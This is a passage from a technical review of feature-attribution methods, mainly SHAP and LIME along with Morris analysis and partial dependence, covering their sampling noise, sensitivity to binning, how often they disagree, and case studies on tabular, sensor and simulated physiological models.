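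These results are worst cases, and a typical small change may have much less effect. Seed noise can also inflate L for LIME, because the formula divides the difference between two explanations by the small distance between their inputs. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.5, two inputs 0.1 apart can appear to have an L of 5 even if their true explanations are identical.

Some of the change comes from the model. Khan, Hill and colleagues prove that an explainer's robustness has a guaranteed minimum that depends on the smoothness of the model, and SHAP is one of the methods they cover (*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, 2022). For a version of LIME that samples around the explained case, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that L is at most

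steepest slope of the model / (2 × standard deviation of the perturbations)

Halving the size of the perturbations therefore doubles the limit. The standard software can exceed that limit when binning is on, because its coefficients jump from one quartile to the next.

An explanation may not need to be more stable than the model it explains. If a forest's stress score jumps by 20 points when heart rate passes 100, an explanation that changes there is accurate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept such changes for debugging, where the analyst wants to trace everything that affects the output, but they think an explanation should be more stable than the model when the aim is to understand the underlying phenomenon.

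### Binned ages and a noise floor

Patel's experiment with rounded ages, from the section on LIME, compared the effect of rounding with the ordinary variation between runs. Patel trained the 200-tree random forest on 32,561 census records to predict from 12 features whether someone earned more than $50,000. Without retraining it, Patel then explained its predictions for the same 120 people under seven conditions. One condition used their recorded ages. The other six replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people.

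Patel ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times per person in each condition. Repeated runs on the recorded ages provided a noise floor, the typical change in age's score when only the seed changes. The table shows how much binning changed age's score, as a multiple of that floor:

| Bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
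| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. In the other four, where the value is below 1, binning still affected LIME, but too little to notice by comparing two runs with different seeds, as the noise floor does. Patel used the same seed for the recorded and binned ages, so those two runs shared their random rows.

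SHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault. With three equal-width bins, the forest received an age of about 29 for everyone under 41. Patel showed that KernelSHAP then gives exactly the values it would give for a 29-year-old against a background whose ages are also binned, so a 40-year-old's attribution should change. LIME still drew its rows from the original ages and fitted a straight line across the steps between bins, which may have smoothed out much of the effect.

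Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed these changes. Binning changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class and had a SHAP value for age that changed by more than it did in 95% of the comparisons between seeds.

Binning the ages hardly changed the rankings, mainly because it altered only one of the 12 features. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings for recorded and binned ages was at least 0.979 for SHAP and 0.986 for LIME, and the top three features were usually the same. Swapping age with its neighbour lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.993, and moving it two places lowers it to 0.979. Even with the coarsest bins, age's share of the total attribution under SHAP typically changed by only about 5 percentage points, too little to move it far in the ranking.

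Two runs of LIME on the same data had a median correlation of 0.944, compared with 0.997 for SHAP. A new seed changes all 12 of LIME's coefficients at once, so several features can change places. The median overlap between the top three features was still 100%, so most of this reordering was further down the list.

LIME's normalised age scores also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much across repeats as SHAP's. But KernelSHAP used about 60,000 model queries (1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each), while LIME used 5,000. Twelve times as many queries would reduce LIME's sampling error by a factor of about 3.5, which might remove most of the difference.

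SHAP looks much more stable in Patel's results than in the study by Hwang and colleagues. Patel appears to have kept the same 40 background rows in every repeat and redrawn only the coalitions, which would leave out the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured.

### Equally good models

Retraining can change an explanation even when the predictions stay almost the same, particularly if the features are correlated. Hwang and colleagues compared how much SHAP explanations changed after retraining and after drawing a new background sample. Retraining generally changed them more on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while the new sample generally changed them more on the two with about 45,000 rows.

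Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP values only for cases where all five models predicted the same class. In 76.8% of comparisons between two models, at least one of the top three features differed. In 8.0%, the two models shared none of their top three features. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

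Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, since a linear model can't represent interactions that trees can. This is plausible, but the comparison also used different estimators, TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, which can treat absent features differently. The logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79% compared with about 82% for the trees.

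To rule out random variation in training, Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, on the same data with different seeds, and the SHAP rankings were identical. This is weak evidence that training noise doesn't matter, because XGBoost by default uses every row and feature for each tree, so changing the seed has almost no effect. Among neural networks, where the seed determines the starting weights, the correlation between two models' rankings was below 0.5 in 34% of comparisons.

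LIME may vary less from model to model. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. They then compared the top feature for 50 test cases:

| Dataset | Models kept | Pairs with different top features, SHAP | Pairs with different top features, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
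| California house prices | 16 | 10% | 3% |
| Wine quality | 27 | 12% | Under 1% |

These rates are much lower than 76.8%, partly because they cover only the first feature and partly because all the remaining models were tree ensembles.

Spieker and colleagues suggest that LIME's linear surrogates tend to identify the same dominant feature in every model, while SHAP preserves more of the differences between models. They therefore warn that agreement between LIME's explanations may hide real differences between the models. LIME's wide default kernel would have this effect, because equally accurate models are likely to behave similarly on average even if they differ near a particular case.

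Metamorphic testing checks whether the results for related inputs are related as expected, so it can be used when nobody knows the correct result. Spieker and colleagues took pairs of models with different top features and tested whether each model responded more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did. When SHAP ranked the features, 76% of the pairs failed on the house data and 66% on the wine data. The researchers conclude that many of the differences come from the explainer. But the test measured sensitivity to a fixed change, which SHAP does not measure, so we should expect some failures even when the SHAP values are correct.

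### Ways to reduce the variation

More samples reduce seed noise in both methods, but a fixed number can be more than some cases need and too few for others. Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to choose the number automatically. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two best candidates and tests whether the same one would probably win with new samples. If the lead is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples would be enough to pass the test, draws them and starts again. If the lead is half the required size, it needs four times as many samples.

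S-LIME also needs an upper limit on the number of rows, because no number of rows will separate two features that are truly tied. In the breast tumour example, with a limit of 10,000 rows, the top four features were the same in all 20 runs, but the fifth sometimes differed, where two features had nearly equal effects. For the sepsis model, the limit was 100,000 rows, and each patient's top feature was the same in every run. Ordinary LIME used only 1,000 rows in these comparisons, so much of the improvement may come simply from the larger samples.

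DLIME gives the same result on every run because it replaces LIME's random artificial rows with real training rows from a cluster near the explained case. Zhou and colleagues point out that DLIME needs access to the training data and works poorly if few rows lie nearby. Fixing LIME's seed also makes runs identical, but the sampling error remains and rerunning LIME no longer reveals it.

An analyst can instead measure the variation and report it. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two indices based on repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index measures whether the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature gets similar coefficients each time. Separate indices are useful because LIME may always select heart rate but give it a coefficient of 3 in one run and 9 in the next.

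Covert and Lee calculate a confidence interval for each KernelSHAP value as the software runs. These intervals can be read like those for μ* in Morris analysis, but they cover only the error from sampling coalitions. They don't include the effect of changing the background data or the model, so the analyst has to vary those separately.

### Stable and wrong

Suppose an alarm score equals the distance between a wearer's heart rate and 70, so a rate of 50 or 90 gives a score of 20. Half the background rows have a rate of 50 and half have 90. A wearer with a rate of 90 has a score of 20, which is also the average score of the background rows, so heart rate's SHAP value is 0.

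To save time, the analyst replaces the background with its average row, which has a heart rate of 70 and a score of 0. Heart rate now gets a SHAP value of +20. Every run gives this value, but it is wrong for the population the analyst meant to use as the background.

Hwang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with k-means, a common way to summarise background data by the centres of clusters. K-means greatly reduced the variation between runs, but on the loan delinquency data its SHAP values were about three to eight times as far from the full-background values as those from random samples. For a decision tree, the top three features differed substantially from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons when the background came from k-means, and in 6% when it came from random samples.

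A less stable method can give more accurate explanations. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to provide correct explanations for comparison. LIME was the least robust of the three, but its explanations were the closest to the correct ones.

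## How often the rankings agree in published comparisons

Published comparisons of SHAP and LIME report anything from nearly identical rankings to negatively correlated ones. Some of this variation comes from differences in the models and data, and some comes from differences in how researchers measured agreement.

### One pair of rankings, several measures

Suppose an analyst explains one minute's stress score with SHAP and with LIME, leaving LIME's binning off. The model is linear and has five independent features:

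| Feature | SHAP value | SHAP rank | LIME slope per standard deviation | LIME rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | +12 | 1 | +6 | 2 |
| Skin conductance | −9 | 2 | +8 | 1 |
| Movement | −5 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Skin temperature | +4 | 4 | +5 | 3 |
| Breathing rate | +1 | 5 | +1 | 5 |

Both explanations are correct. Heart rate is 2 standard deviations above its mean, so its SHAP value is 6 × 2 = 12. Skin conductance has a positive slope but is below its mean this minute, so its SHAP value is negative.

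The last column below shows the average result for two random rankings with random signs:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 2 shared features out of 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 2 shared features out of the 4 that appear in either list | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same-rank agreement, top 3 | No feature has the same rank in both lists | 0 | 0.20 |
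| Sign agreement, top 3 | Only heart rate is in both lists with the same sign | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Spearman correlation, all 5 | 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation, all 5 | (8 − 2) / 10 | 0.60 | 0 |

The Spearman formula is 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Here four features differ by one place, so Σd² is 4. The Kendall correlation is based on the order of each pair of features. The two methods rank 8 of the 10 pairs in the same order and the other 2 in opposite orders.

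An analyst who reports the Spearman correlation will conclude that the rankings are similar, while one who reports same-rank agreement will conclude that the top threes have nothing in common. The overlap also depends on the length of the list. It is 0 for the top feature alone, 1 for the top two, 0.67 for the top three, and always 1 for all five.

Two random top-k lists drawn from n features share k²/n features on average, and any two such lists share at least 2k − n. Two random top-10 lists from 50 features therefore share 2 on average, but any two top-10 lists from 11 features share at least 9. Correlations are also unreliable for short lists. With five features, two random rankings have a 1 in 15 chance of a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more.

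### The disagreement problem

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) that LIME and SHAP ranked many features differently in models of income and credit. The differences were larger for a model that used over 200 features to predict whether a hospital would admit a patient. LIME gave the most importance to the patient's complaints, while SHAP gave the most to demographic features.

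Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. The data scientists instead compared the top features, their order and the signs of their scores, so Krishna and colleagues based their measures of agreement on these.

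They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, the slopes of a neural network's output. The tabular data came from COMPAS, which records seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and from a German dataset with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. Random sampling probably caused little of the disagreement, because the researchers increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much and, for COMPAS, ran KernelSHAP on all 128 coalitions of features.

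For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. With only seven features, two random top-five lists share 3.6 features on average, so the overlap between the methods' top-five lists made agreement look stronger than the correlations did. The methods disagreed more on the German data. On both datasets, they disagreed at least as much for the neural network as for logistic regression.

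The gradient methods fell into two groups. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients around the case being explained. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, agreed closely with integrated gradients. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly, probably because, as in the stress example, the first group measures slopes and the second measures something closer to each feature's share of the prediction.

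Agreement varied even more between text and images. For a model that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had an average top-k overlap of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods switched the same image segments on and off and fitted a linear model to the results, so they differed mainly in how they weighted the combinations. The segments also outlined whole objects, so most images probably had only a few to rank.

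Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, using the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods. Even so, participants judged in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they chose between KernelSHAP and another method, they picked KernelSHAP two-thirds of the time, often because it was familiar or because they thought it suited tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

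*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models for both accuracy and agreement between explanation methods. This produces a different model, so the agreement does not show which explanation of the original model was right.

### Weather and road-temperature models

Flora and colleagues compared global rankings instead of explanations of single predictions. They used three logistic regression models that predict tornadoes, severe hail and severe wind, and a random forest that predicts whether a road surface will freeze. The ranking methods included SHAP, LIME, the models' own coefficients, several kinds of permutation importance, and the standard deviation of each feature's accumulated local effects (ALE) curve.

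On average, two methods shared about six of their top ten features but agreed on the ranks of only two or three. The researchers counted ranks one place apart as a match, which raised the second figure. By that rule, all five features in the stress example match, although only breathing rate has exactly the same rank. The road model had 30 features, so two random top-ten lists would, on average, share 3.3 features and match on the rank of about one.

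In the tornado model, for example, two versions of permutation importance ranked the north–south wind near the ground first. The ALE score ranked the length of the forecast storm track first, and the remaining methods ranked rotation in the lowest 2 kilometres of the atmosphere first. Flora and colleagues found all of these rankings physically plausible, and warned that someone who sees only one of them may take it as confirming what they already believed.

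Some of the disagreement arises because permutation importance measures contributions to accuracy, whereas SHAP, LIME and ALE measure contributions to predictions. But the average agreement between these two groups was about the same as the average over all pairs of methods, so this difference can't fully explain the disagreement. The researchers also attribute some of it to correlated features. Ranks agreed better for the wind and road models, which had weaker interactions. SHAP, LIME and a tree-specific method tended to agree with each other more than with permutation importance.

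The methods agreed better on effect curves, which show how the prediction changes with a feature's value. Partial dependence agreed least with the other methods, particularly in the storm data, where correlations were stronger. It also seriously understated some effects. The curves disagreed mostly in ranges with little data. However, the study scored agreement as 1 minus the root mean squared difference between two curves. That score can be close to 1 when the effects are small, even if the curves slope in opposite directions, so it isn't comparable with the overlap between rankings.

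Flora and colleagues ranked features by ALE curves rather than partial dependence because many features were correlated. Their six-out-of-ten result therefore doesn't show how well a partial dependence ranking would agree with SHAP or LIME.

### Newer comparisons on tabular data

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, explained random forests trained on four public datasets. They used LIME, three versions of SHAP and two other methods. The number of features affects how impressive their overlaps are:

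| Dataset | Features | Reported overlap between top-ten lists | Expected by chance | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 11 | At least 9 for every pair of methods | 9.1 | 9 |
| Heart Diagnosis | 13 | 10 among the SHAP versions | 7.7 | 7 |
| German Credit Risk | 23 | 6 between LIME and SHAP, 10 among the SHAP versions | 4.3 | 0 |
| Cervical Cancer | 35 | 10 between KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP | 2.9 | 0 |

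Any two top-ten lists drawn from 11 features must share at least nine, so the 90% overlap on Adult Income is not evidence of agreement. The German result is more informative. LIME and SHAP shared about two more features than expected by chance, although all the versions of SHAP gave the same top ten.

Kim compared SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and ALE on three datasets, using two boosted-tree models (XGBoost and LightGBM), a random forest and logistic regression. The Spearman correlation between SHAP and LIME ranged from −0.47 on a census dataset with 48,842 rows to 0.92 on a heart disease dataset with 270 rows. SHAP and partial dependence agreed more consistently, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

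LIME was also less stable on the larger dataset. When Kim repeated the explanations, the top-three lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.52, or about two shared features out of three. But instability alone can't easily explain a correlation of −0.47, since pure noise would pull the correlation towards zero, not below it. LIME and SHAP were probably measuring systematically different things in that dataset.

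Kim then added an artificial feature, which had a correlation of 0.9 with an existing one, to the heart disease data. The feature that SHAP had ranked first fell to seventh. Kim describes this as a weakness of SHAP with correlated features in small samples. But the model trained with the new feature may have relied on it instead of the old one. SHAP's new ranking would then accurately describe a different model.

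Adejoh, Owoh and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection*, trained a neural network to detect malware from 52 measurements of a computer's memory. They used LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP to explain the network's predictions on 100 test cases, half of them malicious. The mean Jaccard overlap between the methods' top-ten lists was 0.651, with a standard deviation of 0.136. At that mean, the lists share about eight of their ten features, compared with two expected by chance. Both methods ranked the count of open handles to threads first overall.

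Adejoh and colleagues also measured how stable each method's top ten features were across repeated runs. The stability score was 0.888 for SHAP when they redrew the background data and 0.731 for LIME when they changed the random seed. If these scores are Jaccard overlaps too, two runs of LIME shared about 8.4 of their top ten features, only slightly more than the 7.9 that LIME shared with SHAP. Much of the disagreement between the methods could then come from random variation in LIME. The researchers ran LIME with 1,000 perturbed rows per case, a fifth of the standard software's default, so using more rows might bring the two lists closer together.

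LIME was also the least consistent method in *Explainable AI for Malnutrition Risk Prediction from m-Health and Clinical Data* (2023), which compared it with SHAP and two tree-based rankings.

### Tests with a known answer

Two methods can agree on a ranking and both be wrong. To check whether a ranking is right, researchers need a case where they already know the correct ranking.

Ayad and colleagues created 24 such datasets with two features each. In half of them, the label depended equally on both features through the "exclusive or" rule, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In the other half, the label depended only on the first feature. They varied the correlation between the features and the share of labels they flipped at random, then explained decision trees trained on the data.

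The SHAP versions agreed closely with each other, but their scores were furthest from the intended answers. LIME and a related surrogate method were less affected by noise and correlation, but they gave the irrelevant feature about as much importance as the relevant one. Ayad and colleagues therefore advise against using either method on data with irrelevant features.

The importances treated as correct are debatable. When only the first feature determined the label, the researchers gave the second a "true" importance equal to its correlation with the first. If a tree ignores the second feature, marginal SHAP correctly gives that feature a score of zero, but this would count as an error in the test. In a third of the datasets, the researchers also flipped each label with probability one half, which leaves nothing for a model to learn, so any importance score reflects the tree fitting noise.

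Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, tested explanation methods using 100 equations from physics. They generated 1,000 noise-free training examples from each equation and trained ten kinds of model on them. Two were symbolic regression programs, which search for a formula that fits the data. The researchers then applied each explanation method to both the trained model and the true equation, and compared the results.

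The benchmark judges each method, including SHAP and Morris analysis, by how closely its feature scores for the trained model match its own scores for the equation. It therefore measures how well an explanation withstands the model's errors, and two methods could both get perfect results while ranking the features in opposite orders. It tested Morris analysis only as a global method and LIME only as a local one, so it never compared them directly. It did not include partial dependence.

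For global scores, the main measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional:

| Method | Median cosine similarity across the ten kinds of model |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.99 to 1.00, to two decimal places |
| Morris analysis | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Random scores | 0.80 to 0.90 |

Random scores do so well because cosine similarity is insensitive to order when all the scores are positive. If one method gives two features scores of 2 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 2, the order is reversed but the cosine similarity is still 12/13, or 0.92. The researchers also measured the size of the errors, and by this measure Morris analysis was more sensitive to the model's accuracy than the other global methods were. Their formula for the Morris score is the signed mean, μ, rather than μ*.

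Morris analysis was much faster. Its median time was 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per model, compared with 12 to 111 seconds for global SHAP.

Among the local methods, SHAP had smaller errors for black-box models. LIME had similar errors for every kind of model, even symbolic regression, which had the smallest errors with every other method. The two symbolic regression programs together found the exact equation in about 42% of cases. In those cases, LIME's explanations of the model and the equation can differ only because of LIME's random sampling, so sampling error probably accounts for much of LIME's poor result.

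Aldeia and de França also tried four harder problems. In one, the output is a rapidly oscillating function of one feature, and the other four features have no effect. None of the models learned this function. A typical formula from one of the symbolic regression programs used all five features, so even a perfect explanation of that formula would assign importance to the four irrelevant ones.

Nobody knows the true equation behind real data, so in Part II of their study Flora and colleagues used the model's performance as a standard. The rankings differed somewhat less after they excluded methods that gave high ranks to features with little effect on performance. This test is reasonable for permutation importance but less fair to SHAP, LIME and ALE, which don't measure contributions to accuracy.

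### Well-studied and neglected pairs

Researchers have compared SHAP with LIME far more often than any other pair of the four methods. The evidence on rankings is uneven:

| Pair | Evidence |
|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | Spearman correlations from −0.47 to 0.92 in Kim; 6 of the top 10 features shared on German Credit Risk in Ayad and colleagues; about 8 of 10 in Adejoh and colleagues |
| SHAP and partial dependence | Spearman correlations from 0.55 to 0.90 in Kim |
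| SHAP and Morris analysis | Largely the same top three inputs in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, with SHAP applied to a surrogate of the simulator |
| LIME and partial dependence | Effect curves in Flora and colleagues, but not rankings |
| Morris analysis with LIME or partial dependence | No direct comparison in any of these studies |

The correlations between SHAP and partial dependence fit the earlier results of Ferrere and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 between rankings by SHAP and rankings by main effects. Both sets of results suggest that SHAP and partial dependence usually give similar rankings, except where a feature acts mainly through interactions.

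The missing comparison between Morris analysis and partial dependence would be particularly useful, because μ* includes interactions in full and partial dependence leaves them out. In the four-input formula worked out earlier, their rankings had a correlation of −0.78. That formula had an unusually strong interaction, and these studies don't show how often trained models behave like it. InterpretML already includes all four methods, so software is not an obstacle to the comparison.

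## Sensor and physiological models

Most of the comparisons so far used tables in which each row describes a separate defendant, borrower or storm. Sensor and physiological data usually come from long recordings of a few machines or people, or from simulators of them. This difference affects feature rankings in several ways.

### How recordings affect a ranking

**Overlapping windows.** Analysts usually cut a recording into windows and compute the features for each window to make one row. If one-minute windows start every ten seconds, neighbouring rows share 50 seconds of data, and a thousand rows contain only about 167 separate minutes. The standard error of a global importance score is then roughly √6, or 2.4, times what the usual formula gives, so two features may be tied even though the analysis seems to separate them. A random split also puts near-copies of the same row in the training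 and test data. The model can then score well by recognising particular moments, and the ranking will reflect what it memorised.

*Validation and interpretation of a multimodal drowsiness detection system* (Hasan, Watling and Larue, 2023) uses recordings of brain waves (EEG), eye movements (EOG) and the heart's electrical activity (ECG). It takes several features from the ECG alone. These include heart rate and the interval between beats, which carry the same information, as well as the signal's low-frequency power, its high-frequency power and the ratio of the two.

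Rankings can underrate a sensor that supplies many features. Suppose the EEG moves a drowsiness score by 12 points, and the model spreads this effect evenly over six correlated EEG features. Each gets 2 points, so a blink feature worth 5 points ranks first, although the EEG as a whole moves the score more than twice as much.

The spread of a feature's SHAP values can depend on whether the background includes other people. Suppose a stress score rises by 0.5 points for each additional beat per minute of heart rate. Wearers' average heart rates have a standard deviation of 12 beats per minute, and each wearer's heart rate varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 5. Heart rate's SHAP values have a standard deviation of 6.5 points if the background includes everyone, but only 2.5 if it includes just the wearer's own recordings.

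Suppose the SHAP values for skin temperature have a standard deviation of 4 points, all of it from changes during each wearer's day. Skin temperature then ranks below heart rate with the first background and above it with the second. The first ranking mainly shows which features make scores differ between wearers, and the second shows which features make the same wearer's scores differ between calm and stressful moments.

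A simulator may reject combinations of input values that are physically impossible. The Pulse simulator accepts a diastolic blood pressure (the lowest between heartbeats) of at most 75% of the systolic pressure (the peak). *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* varied systolic pressure from 90 to 120 mmHg and diastolic from 60 to 80. At a systolic pressure of 90, the highest diastolic pressure that Pulse accepts is 67.5, so it could not run part of the Morris grid.

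The researchers lowered the diastolic pressure to the limit when necessary, but still divided each change in output by the planned step. Nine of the 20 diastolic steps were shorter than planned. Five covered only 0.83 mmHg instead of 13.33, which makes a straight-line effect look one-sixteenth of its true size. Dividing by the actual steps typically multiplied diastolic pressure's μ* by 2.4 and moved it into the top three in nine of the study's 48 rankings. In eight other steps, a change in systolic pressure moved the limit and therefore changed diastolic pressure too, which mixed the two effects.

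### A data-centre temperature model

*A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting* (Hriez, 2026) compares four explanation methods on a model that forecasts air temperature at a server's inlet and outlet. A statistical time-series model makes a first forecast, and a small neural network then predicts the error in that forecast from the ten previous errors, or residuals. These are the features, numbered from Residual_t1 (the most recent) to Residual_t10.

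The data came from airflow simulations of a server room in Poznań, Poland. Nine scenarios combined three room temperatures (24, 27 and 30 °C) with three increases in server load. For each scenario and sensor, Hriez ranked the residuals by SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance. For LIME and integrated gradients, Hriez averaged the absolute values over 50 cases.

| Spearman correlation | Inlet sensor | Outlet sensor |
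|---|---|---|
| Among SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Between LIME and each of those three | 0.44 to 0.85 | 0.51 to 0.91 |

SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance gave identical rankings for the outlet sensor in seven of the nine scenarios. All three methods attributed most of the importance to the four most recent residuals.

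This close agreement may be due more to the model than to the methods. All ten features are the same series at different delays, so their distributions are almost identical. If the neural network is nearly linear, all three methods will rank the residuals by the size of their weights. Permutation importance grows with the square of the weight, so a residual with half the largest weight would get about a quarter of the top score. This fits the study's finding that permutation importance gave lower scores but kept nearly the same order.

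Residual_t1 had a LIME score of zero in every scenario, although the other methods often ranked it first. Hriez attributes the disagreement to LIME's local approximation. Before comparing the methods, Hriez rescaled each one's scores so that the lowest of the ten became 0 and the highest became 1. A feature with a score of zero could therefore still have a nonzero LIME coefficient. If LIME's average coefficients had ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, the feature with 0.2 would have scored zero.

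Rescaling doesn't explain why the same feature came last every time. Random variation in LIME is an unlikely cause, because it would put different features last in different scenarios.

The published correlations contain a clue. Without ties, the Spearman correlation between two rankings of ten features can be 0.503 or 0.515 but nothing in between. One of the reported correlations with LIME is 0.5106, which is possible only if some features have exactly the same score. Suppose LIME tied Residual_t1 with Residual_t10 at the bottom and otherwise ranked the residuals exactly as the other methods did, with Residual_t10 last in their rankings. The correlation would then depend only on where the other methods ranked Residual_t1:

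| Rank of Residual_t1 by the other methods | Spearman correlation with LIME |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5106 |
| 2nd | 0.6140 |
| 3rd | 0.7052 |
| 6th | 0.9058 |

The outlet results include all four values to four decimal places. At 24 °C, for example, the other methods ranked Residual_t1 first for two of the load increases and second for the third. The reported correlations with LIME range from 0.5106 to 0.6140.

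Two averages of 50 coefficients would almost never be exactly equal by chance, so an error in processing LIME's output seems more likely than a property of LIME. A text search may have confused the two names. With binning on, LIME labels its coefficients with conditions such as "Residual_t10 > 0.4", which also contains "Residual_t1". A script that searched the labels for each feature's name could therefore replace the most recent residual's score with the oldest one's. If the oldest residual's score was the lowest, rescaling would turn both into zero.

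This is a guess about the code. The paper doesn't settle it, but LIME's raw coefficients would. If the guess is right, LIME largely agreed with the other methods, at least for the outlet sensor.

The rankings also explain only the neural network's correction, not the first forecast, which uses readings from a second sensor as well.

### Scoring explanations of a steel furnace

In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of an industrial model against known answers. They simulated an electric arc furnace, which melts metal. The output was the share of carbon in the steel, and the inputs included the arc's power and the rates at which operators add oxygen and carbon. Because the simulator consists of equations, the researchers could calculate how steeply the output actually changes with each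 input.

They trained models on about 10,000 simulated samples with varying amounts of input noise. They compared the true slopes with explanations from SHAP, LIME, plain gradients, gradients averaged over ten similar cases, and a local version of accumulated local effects (ALE). A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and models that had learned nothing useful scored about 0.55.

Averaged gradients and local ALE matched the true slopes well when the model was an accurate boosted-tree model. SHAP and LIME did worse, and in a simpler test with a two-feature polynomial, they failed to recover the slopes even without noise.

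However, the scoring method is unfair to SHAP. Kantz and colleagues multiplied every method's number by the feature's value before comparing it with the truth, which they had also multiplied by the feature's value. This is reasonable for a slope, but a SHAP value already includes the feature's distance from its average. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, both features average zero, and the case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2:

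| | x₁ | x₂ | Larger after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | 1 | 1 | |
| True slope × feature value | 1 | −2 | x₁ |
| SHAP value | 1 | −2 | |
| SHAP value × feature value | 1 | 4 | x₂ |

The next step rescales each row so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1. The true values become 1 and 0, and SHAP's become 0 and 1. An exactly correct SHAP explanation therefore gets a score of 0, the lowest possible.

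Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours methods that estimate slopes. The experiment confirms that SHAP values aren't slopes, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Its results on model accuracy are more useful. As noise made the models less accurate, the slope-based explanations moved further from the real process. But a small amount of noise improved the explanations of boosted trees. The researchers suggest that it smoothed the models' slopes. An engineer who wants to learn about the furnace, not just the model, should therefore check the model's accuracy before reading any ranking.

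### Morris analysis and SHAP on a simulated patient

The Pulse study is the most detailed comparison of Morris analysis with SHAP on a physiological system. The researchers varied seven inputs: heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, breathing rate, the volume of each breath, the share of oxygen in the inhaled air, and the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. They recorded six outputs, including heart rate, average blood pressure, and the amounts of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood.

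The researchers used eight settings, each pairing a male or female body with healthy lungs or one of three severities of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Each setting had 20 Morris trajectories of eight runs, which made 160 runs per setting and 1,280 in total. They used the same trajectories in every setting, so differences between settings couldn't come from the choice of points.

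The top three inputs in the median ranking accounted for 93% of the sum of all inputs' μ* values. Systolic pressure had the largest effect on average blood pressure in all eight settings, and inhaled oxygen had the largest effect on blood oxygen in mild and moderate lung failure.

The researchers then trained a random forest for each output and explained it with TreeSHAP. They used only the 663 runs that had passed checks for rejected inputs, failed calculations, implausible outputs and outputs that had not settled. Each forest used all eight settings, plus sex and severity, as features.

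| Comparison | Result | Expected from random rankings of seven inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Places shared in the top threes, all settings pooled | 17 of 18 | 7.7 of 18 |
| Separate rankings with the same top three | 23 of 48 | 1.4 of 48 |
| Separate rankings sharing at least two of the top three | 44 of 48 | 17.8 of 48 |

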